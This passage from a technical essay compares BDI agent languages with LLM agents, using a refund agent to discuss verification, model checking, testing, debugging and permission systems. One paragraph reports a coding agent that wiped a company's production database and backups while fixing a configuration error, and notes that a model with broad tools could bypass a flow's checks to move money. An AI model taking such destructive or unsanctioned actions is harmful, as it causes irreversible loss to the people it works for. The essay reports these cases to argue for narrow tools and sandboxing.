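Wang and colleagues demonstrate another method on one AgentSPEX workflow, which extracts a paper's title, citation and abstract. Each step has preconditions, which must hold when it starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. For instance, the citation step requires a non-empty title and a valid web address, and must produce a citation in valid BibTeX, a standard format. Before the workflow runs, a checker tests whether the earlier steps' postconditions supply what each step requires.

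For example, the step that fetches the abstract may find none and return "None", so its postcondition guarantees only that the value exists, but the final step needs non-empty text. Checking the specification before it runs catches this gap, and adding a check between the two steps closes it.

Applied to the refund agent, the method handles the $100 limit without extra nodes. The precondition of `pay` would be:

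`covered = yes ∧ (amount ≤ 100 ∨ approved = yes) ∧ ¬withdrawn`

Two routes lead to `pay`. On the direct one, the order of the edges at `decide` ensures the amount is at most $100. On the other, the edge from `approve` ensures staff said yes. Either fact satisfies the middle condition, and the other two conditions hold on both routes.

A check before the run can't prove that a model will meet its postconditions. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the conditions again on the trace of a finished run, and all of them held. Output can meet such conditions and still be wrong, as when a citation is valid BibTeX but belongs to the wrong paper. Wang and colleagues present their single example as a demonstration and leave wider formal verification to future work. They write that such verification is difficult when the control flow is inside general-purpose code. It is harder there, but programmers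 have attached pre- and postconditions to ordinary programs since the 1960s.

### Model checking for goals and rules

Researchers check AgentSpeak and GOAL programs with model checking, in which a tool explores every possible execution and tests each one against a formula. They use this method because the programs have no fixed graph to search, since the interpreter works out the order of steps during the run.

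Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply it to BDI agents that control search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control. Nobody can model the physical world completely, so they check the agent's decisions given its beliefs. With □ for "always" and B for "the agent believes", they replace the first formula below with the second:

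`□ ¬bad`

`□ B ¬bad`

The tool feeds the agent every possible combination of perceptions and checks what it decides. For the refund agent, the perceptions would include the models' judgements and the staff's answers. With A for the agent's last action, a developer could check:

`□ (A pay → B covered ∧ (¬B large ∨ B approved))`

The tool would also try a withdrawal at every possible moment. In the AgentSpeak version, it could find and print the run in which the customer withdraws just after the interpreter has chosen the payment plan.

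Anything about the outside world has to be stated as an explicit assumption, for example that the customer has the money whenever the agent believes it has paid. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not their external effects. A language model fits this scheme well because its judgement is like a sensor reading. A check can show that the agent never pays a refund it believes the policy excludes, even though that belief may be false.

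Model checking can take a long time. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a comparison in which a tool that runs the agent's actual program needed 9 hours for a property that SPIN, a standard model checker, verified in 65 seconds. However, SPIN needs a faithful translation of the program.

vGOAL extends GOAL for decisions that must be safe, and Yang and Holvoet translate its programs automatically for two fast model checkers. They prove that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. One checker tests what can or must happen, and the other also calculates probabilities. In their warehouse, three robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station and have to avoid collisions. With one delivery per robot, the system had 1,799 states and the analysis took under two minutes. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven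 hours, nearly all of it spent generating the states. Splitting this case into eleven smaller ones cut the time to about 25 minutes. A fault in a smaller case proves that the full system has one, but Yang and Holvoet don't prove that the full system is sound if the smaller cases are clean.

In a vGOAL specification, the developer writes each action's effects and its probability of success, which the translation sets to 1 if omitted. The GOAL refund agent, for example, pays again if a confirmation gets lost. The model checker would miss this fault unless the developer listed a lost confirmation among the effects of `pay_refund`.

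### Wrong judgements and broad tools

The $80 kettle that arrived 45 days ago passes every check described here, even though the model's answer was wrong. The answer was one of those allowed, the amount was under the limit and the steps ran in the right order.

Proofs and tests can still be combined to estimate the most a shop could lose. Suppose 10,000 customers a year ask for small refunds that the policy doesn't cover, and the model wrongly returns "yes" for 1% of them. The shop then makes about 100 wrong payments of at most $100 each, for a total of at most about $10,000. The checker can prove the $100 limit, but the 1% error rate can only be estimated from tests or traces.

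This calculation assumes one run per request. If a customer sends the same request twice, two runs may start, and each can pay the refund without breaking any rule of the flow. `pay_refund` therefore has to check the shop's records for an earlier refund.

A step with broad tools can bypass the order. If a developer lets the model at `decide` run code to count days, and the same environment contains the payment service's password, the model can move money from `decide`. `withdrawal` still dominates `pay` in the graph, but the payment doesn't go through `pay`. Chen and colleagues describe a real case in which a coding agent, trying to fix a configuration error, wiped a company's production database and its backups within seconds. Its credentials allowed far more than the task needed, and no step required a person's confirmation. For the refund agent, the developer should give the payment password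 only to `pay_refund` and run the model's code in a sandbox that can't reach the payment service.

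## What agent programming languages teach about LLM agents

Experience with AgentSpeak, GOAL and similar languages suggests four lessons for building agents. In those languages, a developer writes every plan or rule and an interpreter chooses among them by a fixed procedure. In an LLM agent, a model may make the choice instead, which strengthens some lessons and weakens others.

### Keep the goal apart from the plan

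An agent that stores its goal separately from its plan can replace a plan that fails, and a program can check whether the agent has reached the goal.

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes an agent that has to get home by train, bicycle or bus. It walks to the station and finds the trains are delayed, so the train plan fails. The interpreter then looks for another plan whose condition holds now. If it is raining, the agent can't cycle, so it takes the bus. The interpreter skips plans that have already failed, so the agent can't try the same one forever.

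If each of a goal's j plans fails with probability q, independently of the others, the goal fails only when all of them do:

`P(goal fails) = q^j`

Winikoff and Cranefield apply this to an agent with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and four levels of goals. Each action fails 5% of the time. The main goal fails in 98% of runs without second attempts and in 0.86% with them.

An LLM agent would probably gain less, because its failures often have a common cause. Suppose each of three plans fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.8% of runs. Now suppose each plan still fails 20% of the time, but the model misreads the policy in 5% of runs and every plan relies on that reading. All three then fail in about 5.4% of runs.

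The agent also has to detect the failure. A wrong "yes" on the refund policy looks like success, so the agent never tries another plan.

The success check carries over better to LLM agents. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) gives each plan a goal condition, which the interpreter tests in every cycle. Once the agent believes the condition is met, the interpreter drops the plan and any subplans it started. For a refund, the condition could be that the payment service has a record of the money going out. If the confirmation gets lost, an agent that checks for that record before trying again won't pay twice. The check works the same way whether a written plan or a model led to the payment.

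The check is weaker when success is a matter of judgement. In *astra-langchain4j*, Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026) built a tic-tac-toe player in which one model call proposed a move and another judged it. The judging call sometimes rejected a move that would have stopped the opponent from winning. At times it rejected every available move, and the agent got stuck in a loop. A current model would surely play better than the one used, GPT-4o mini from 2024, but any agent whose success check is a model call still needs a limit on attempts, like the refund agent's limit of four drafts.

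### Keep reactions inside the plan they concern

An agent should be able to react to events while executing a plan, and the code for the reaction should be part of that plan.

The AgentSpeak refund agent does only the first of these. Its withdrawal plan is written separately, and only the condition `.intend(handle(O))` connects it to refunds. Bordini and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of BDI languages. The developer knows which goal a reaction serves, but neither the source code nor the running agent contains that information.

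One example is an agent that invites others to bid for a task and awards the contract when everyone has answered or four seconds have passed. In ordinary Jason, separate plans respond to offers and refusals, and more than one of them can start the award, so the developer has to add a test that no award is already under way. In the extended version of Jason, the main plan has three steps: invite bids, collect them and award the contract. The reactions to offers and refusals are inside the collecting step and can only end it, so the award happens once, as the next step in the plan.

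The refund agent could use the same structure. In this sketch, the sign `<:` introduces a goal condition:

```
+!handle(O) {
   <- find_order(O); judge_policy(O); !settle(O); !reply(O).

   +!settle(O) <: refunded(O) | refused(O) | withdrawn(O) {
      // plans for approval and payment
   }
}
```

If the customer withdraws while staff are deciding, the goal condition of `settle` becomes true. The interpreter then drops that step and goes on to the reply, so the program needs no separate withdrawal plan. The interpreter also tests the condition before each new step, whereas the earlier version tested for a withdrawal only when it chose the payment plan. As in the earlier version, the condition has to exclude payments that have already begun.

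Bordini and colleagues found that the extended versions of Jason and ASTRA, a related language, both ran the bidding example faster than the originals, partly because the extended Jason agent ignores offers and refusals until it starts collecting them. The researchers accept that this gain may be specific to their example. Their full paper, published in November 2026, six years after a short version, doesn't test whether programmers make fewer mistakes.

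In an LLM agent, the event is often a message in ordinary language, and the agent has to work out which plan it concerns. Suppose a customer with two open refunds writes "never mind about the kettle". An interpreter can match order numbers exactly, but matching this message to an order requires a model. Keeping the reaction inside the plan makes the model's task easier, because while the kettle refund is open, the program can use the model to check whether a new message withdraws that request. A "yes" can end only that refund. In the prompt-only version, the sentence about withdrawals applies to the whole conversation, and no program limits its effect to one order.

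### Flexible plan choice is costly to test

The freedom to choose another plan makes an agent more robust, but it also multiplies the behaviour that someone has to test. Winikoff and Cranefield count the paths through an agent in which each goal has j plans and each plan has k subgoals. With d levels of goals and no failures, the number of ways to succeed is:

`n(d) = j × n(d − 1)^k`, with `n(0) = 1`

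The agent picks one of j plans and must then achieve all k of its subgoals, each in any of n(d − 1) ways. For j = k = 2, the formula gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 paths for one to four levels.

Second attempts add many more. Take one goal with two plans, A and B, each consisting of a single action. Without second attempts, there are two ways to succeed. With them, the agent can also succeed with B after A has failed, or with A after B has failed, which makes four. The numbers then grow quickly:

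| Levels of goals | Successful paths, no second attempts | With second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The three-level agent contains only 62 actions. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

Real agents are less regular than this, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a business process that the carmaker Daimler had built from 57 goals. It had 294,912 successful paths without second attempts and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with them, depending on the number of actions assumed per plan. They conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. Developers could reduce the number of paths by turning off second attempts or keeping the plans shallow, but they would lose the robustness that made this kind of agent attractive.

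That conclusion depends on requiring a test for every path. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) uses a weaker criterion, which requires the tests together to take every branch at least once. The three-level agent then needs 141 tests, which is manageable. An ordinary program of the same size, with a typical number of exception handlers, needs up to 122. Across four sizes of agent, the BDI version needed more tests than the ordinary program in three cases, by a factor of up to 3.5, and fewer in the fourth.

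Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimum, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it has already done. For example, one test might cover a large refund that is approved and paid at the first attempt, and another a small refund that is paid after a failed attempt. Together they cover the approval and retry branches, but neither shows whether a large refund needs a new approval when the first payment fails.

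If a model chooses between listed plans, developers can still test every branch with preset answers, as in the Python test of a staff refusal. They can't do this for an open-ended agent loop, because it has no list of branches.

Developers can also derive tests from the requirements. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) tests agents against short written accounts of what users and the system need. The number of tests then depends on the requirements, not the number of paths. This suits LLM agents well, especially if code enforces the most important requirements. For example, if `pay_refund` itself refuses large payments without approval, a few tests of that function cover every path that leads to it.

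### Show beliefs and goals in the debugger

To debug a program made of beliefs and goals, a developer needs to see them. When the AgentSpeak refund agent doesn't pay, the cause may be that the payment plan's condition never held, rather than a faulty line of code. The developer then has to know which beliefs the agent had at that moment and which plans they ruled out.

Daimler's engineers ran into this problem with a prototype that had about 60 goals, 85 plans and 100 variables. A single model of the process had to work in ten test scenarios. In the account that Winikoff and Cranefield partly reproduce, the engineers write that changing one variable could activate many goals and skip others. Plans could also switch goals off and on, which the diagram of goals didn't show. Finding conditions that worked in every scenario was one of their biggest challenges, so they developed tools for analysing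 the model and search functions for goals and variables.

A fault can go unnoticed in the same way in a much smaller agent. In *Implementing Agents in JavaScript*, Kampik (2025) programs a porter that locks and unlocks a door on request. If the door is already locked, a request to lock it stays among the porter's beliefs, and such requests pile up until the porter can act on them. A log of the porter's actions would show nothing wrong until the door locked for no apparent reason.

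For LLM agents, a debugger can show the stored state and the context of each call, but not how the model used them. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by comparing a model with an older knowledge-based system. When given a fact, the older system stores it and uses it in later reasoning, but a fact in a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training.

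Suppose the refund prompt gives a limit of 30 days, but the model answers as if the limit were 60. The developer can only test possible causes by rerunning the call. In AgentSpeak, by contrast, the stored beliefs and the selection rule fully explain why the interpreter chose a plan.

### Why few developers adopted these languages

Kampik attributes the low adoption partly to a steep learning curve. AgentSpeak and its dialects resemble the logic language Prolog, so a newcomer has to learn logic programming and agent concepts at the same time. Bădică and colleagues add that some agent platforms haven't kept up with current software engineering practice.

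Bădică and colleagues also describe a problem that held back rule-based expert systems. People had to extract each rule from specialists by hand, and the system failed on any question the rules didn't cover. An AgentSpeak plan library has a similar weakness, since an agent without a plan for exchanges can't handle an exchange. All these explanations are plausible, but they come from researchers in the field, not from developers who tried the languages and gave up.

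Kampik's solution is to bring the concepts into a language that developers already use. Beliefs become an ordinary JavaScript object. A plan becomes a pair of functions, one that tests the beliefs and one that returns actions. The same idea in Python might look like this:

```python
plans = [
    (lambda b: b.covered and b.amount > 100 and not b.asked,
     ask_approval),
    (lambda b: b.covered and (b.amount <= 100 or b.approved)
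               and not b.withdrawn and not b.paid,
     pay_refund),
]

def cycle(beliefs, news):
    beliefs = revise(beliefs, news)
    active = [act for condition, act in plans if condition(beliefs)]
    return beliefs, [act(beliefs) for act in active]
```

Any Python programmer can read this, and ordinary test tools work on it. But the developer loses much of what AgentSpeak's interpreter provides. This simple version has no stack of subgoals and no handling of failed plans. It also runs every plan whose condition holds, whereas AgentSpeak picks one. Two plans that shouldn't run together therefore need mutually exclusive conditions.

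Kampik's library, JS-son, provides such a loop. In one of its examples, the agent calls a language model to write excuses for a student who hasn't done the homework. The agent's only plan stays active until an excuse is accepted. Each time the surrounding program rejects one, the agent adds the reason to its beliefs and includes it in the next prompt. The APPL version of the refund agent's redrafting loop does the same. JS-son doesn't yet reliably support waiting for a model's reply within a cycle, so Kampik runs the example on a three-second timer.

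### Calling a model from an agent language

Collier and colleagues took the opposite approach and added language models to ASTRA. Their library, released as part of the language, lets a plan send a prompt to an OpenAI or Google model and extract values from the reply. It can also turn selected beliefs into sentences and insert them into the prompt, which gives the developer an exact record of the beliefs the model received.

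They rebuilt a travel planner from AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, in which four model-based assistants take turns to improve an itinerary. The rebuild was easy, and they conclude that many such "multi-agent" workflows could be written as a few plans in a single agent.

The models' decisions were poor. At tic-tac-toe, GPT-4o mini consistently lost to a program that always takes the first free square, and sometimes picked an occupied square. Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better. When the agent began by asking the model whether it was in danger of losing, it beat the simple program for a while, but on a later day the same code lost again. In a block-stacking task, the agent could build one tower but failed at a second.

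These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, because GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small models even in 2024. Collier and colleagues also don't report the number of games played. But a plan can still block a move to an occupied square, whichever model generates it.

### Permissions in place of beliefs

Probabilistic Agentic Programming, a proposal for a new programming paradigm, starts from this kind of refusal. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, contrast it with BDI. A BDI program describes what an agent believes, wants and intends to do. Their approach describes what the agent is allowed to do, on whose authority, and what evidence it must leave. They put it into practice in a language called Touba, in which part of a refund agent might look like this:

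```
agent RefundClerk
  takes order as Text
  gives Text
  responsibility "Pay refunds that staff have approved."
  uses PayRefund
  callable_by agent RefundDesk
```

The last two lines are enforced. `RefundClerk` can call `PayRefund`, and `RefundDesk` can pay a refund only by delegating to `RefundClerk`. The `responsibility` line is only a description, so nothing in this listing makes the agent wait for staff approval. The developer has to add an approval step separately.

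In the underlying theory, a tool call starts only if this condition holds:

`all checks pass ∧ (approval given ∨ not required) ∧ run active ∧ calls used < limit`

The eight checks include whether the agent declared the tool, whether the caller may use the agent, and whether the inputs have the right types. Lo and colleagues prove that no LLM reply can start a tool call that fails these checks. The proof assumes that the checks are correct and that every call goes through them. It covers a simplified model of the system, not Touba's actual compiler.

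Scripted tests of the real software gave the expected results. When an agent tried to call a tool that only its subordinate could use, the runtime blocked the call. It also blocked a write to a journal, even after a person had approved the step, because the tool lacked write permission. With a limit of one call, it allowed the first write and blocked the second.

Approval is looser in Touba than in the theory, where it applies to one specific operation. Touba's approval lets the program continue from a certain point, so a shop would still have to check that it pays the amount that staff approved.

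Lo and colleagues also compared Touba with three common frameworks on seven business tasks, such as purchasing and invoice checking. They tested Touba in two setups, one that receives the model's choices as function calls and one that receives them as a structured reply. With seven models and five repetitions of each task, this made 1,225 runs. A program checked the stored records to see whether each run had succeeded, or the final answer in the one task that changed no records.

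| Method | Failures in 245 runs | Of these, with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Touba, function calls | 5 | 5 |
| LangGraph | 9 | 5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 17 | 14 |
| LangChain | 17 | 10 |
| Touba, structured reply | 19 | 14 |

The two Touba versions enforce the same permissions but came first and last, so the differences can't be due to the permissions alone. With only seven tasks, they may be due to chance. In more than half of the failures, a run with one of the other frameworks reached the limit of 12 service calls.

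The runtime never refused an action in Touba's business runs, so those runs provide no evidence of how much protection the permissions give. Lo and colleagues also did not build an equally strict agent in Python or another ordinary programming language, and they acknowledge that they would need a matched comparison to show an advantage over one.

### Whether a capable model needs the structure

With GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, every method completed every run, 525 in all. This supports an objection to all four lessons. If a capable model already picks a sensible plan, notices when the plan fails and reacts to new messages, developers shouldn't need to write beliefs, goals and plan libraries.

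The result suggests that strong models don't need an agent language for tasks like these. But in all three frameworks, ordinary application code set the order of the stages, selected the tools for each stage and counted the calls, so the result doesn't show that the models can work without structure.

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, borrow the term "eliminativism" from earlier work to describe the broader trend of treating concepts such as beliefs and intentions as unnecessary once a model produces the behaviour. They accept that this can be quicker and may do no harm in simple systems with few agents, but object that it weakens the basis for engineering larger ones. Bădică and colleagues similarly warn that developers of LLM agents risk re-solving problems that earlier researchers had solved.

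The best reply to the objection is that the developer of the AgentSpeak program can list every plan that contains `pay_refund` and read its condition before a run. If a model makes up its plan during the run, the developer has no plan to read beforehand, and can't tell from a long record of good choices what the model will do in an unusual case.

This reply is right about individual actions but weaker about whole runs. A BDI agent with 62 actions can have six trillion successful paths, so nobody can inspect all of its behaviour in advance either. The developer can still inspect the list of possible actions and the condition on each. Developers of LLM agents can do the same without a plan library or a new language, if the tools are narrow and the risky ones check their own conditions.

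A model can then be allowed to handle cases that no plan covers. If a customer wants to exchange a broken kettle for a different model and have the $20 difference refunded, the AgentSpeak agent has no suitable plan. A language model could put one together using the shop's tools, and `pay_refund` would still check the order, the amount and any approval before releasing the $20.
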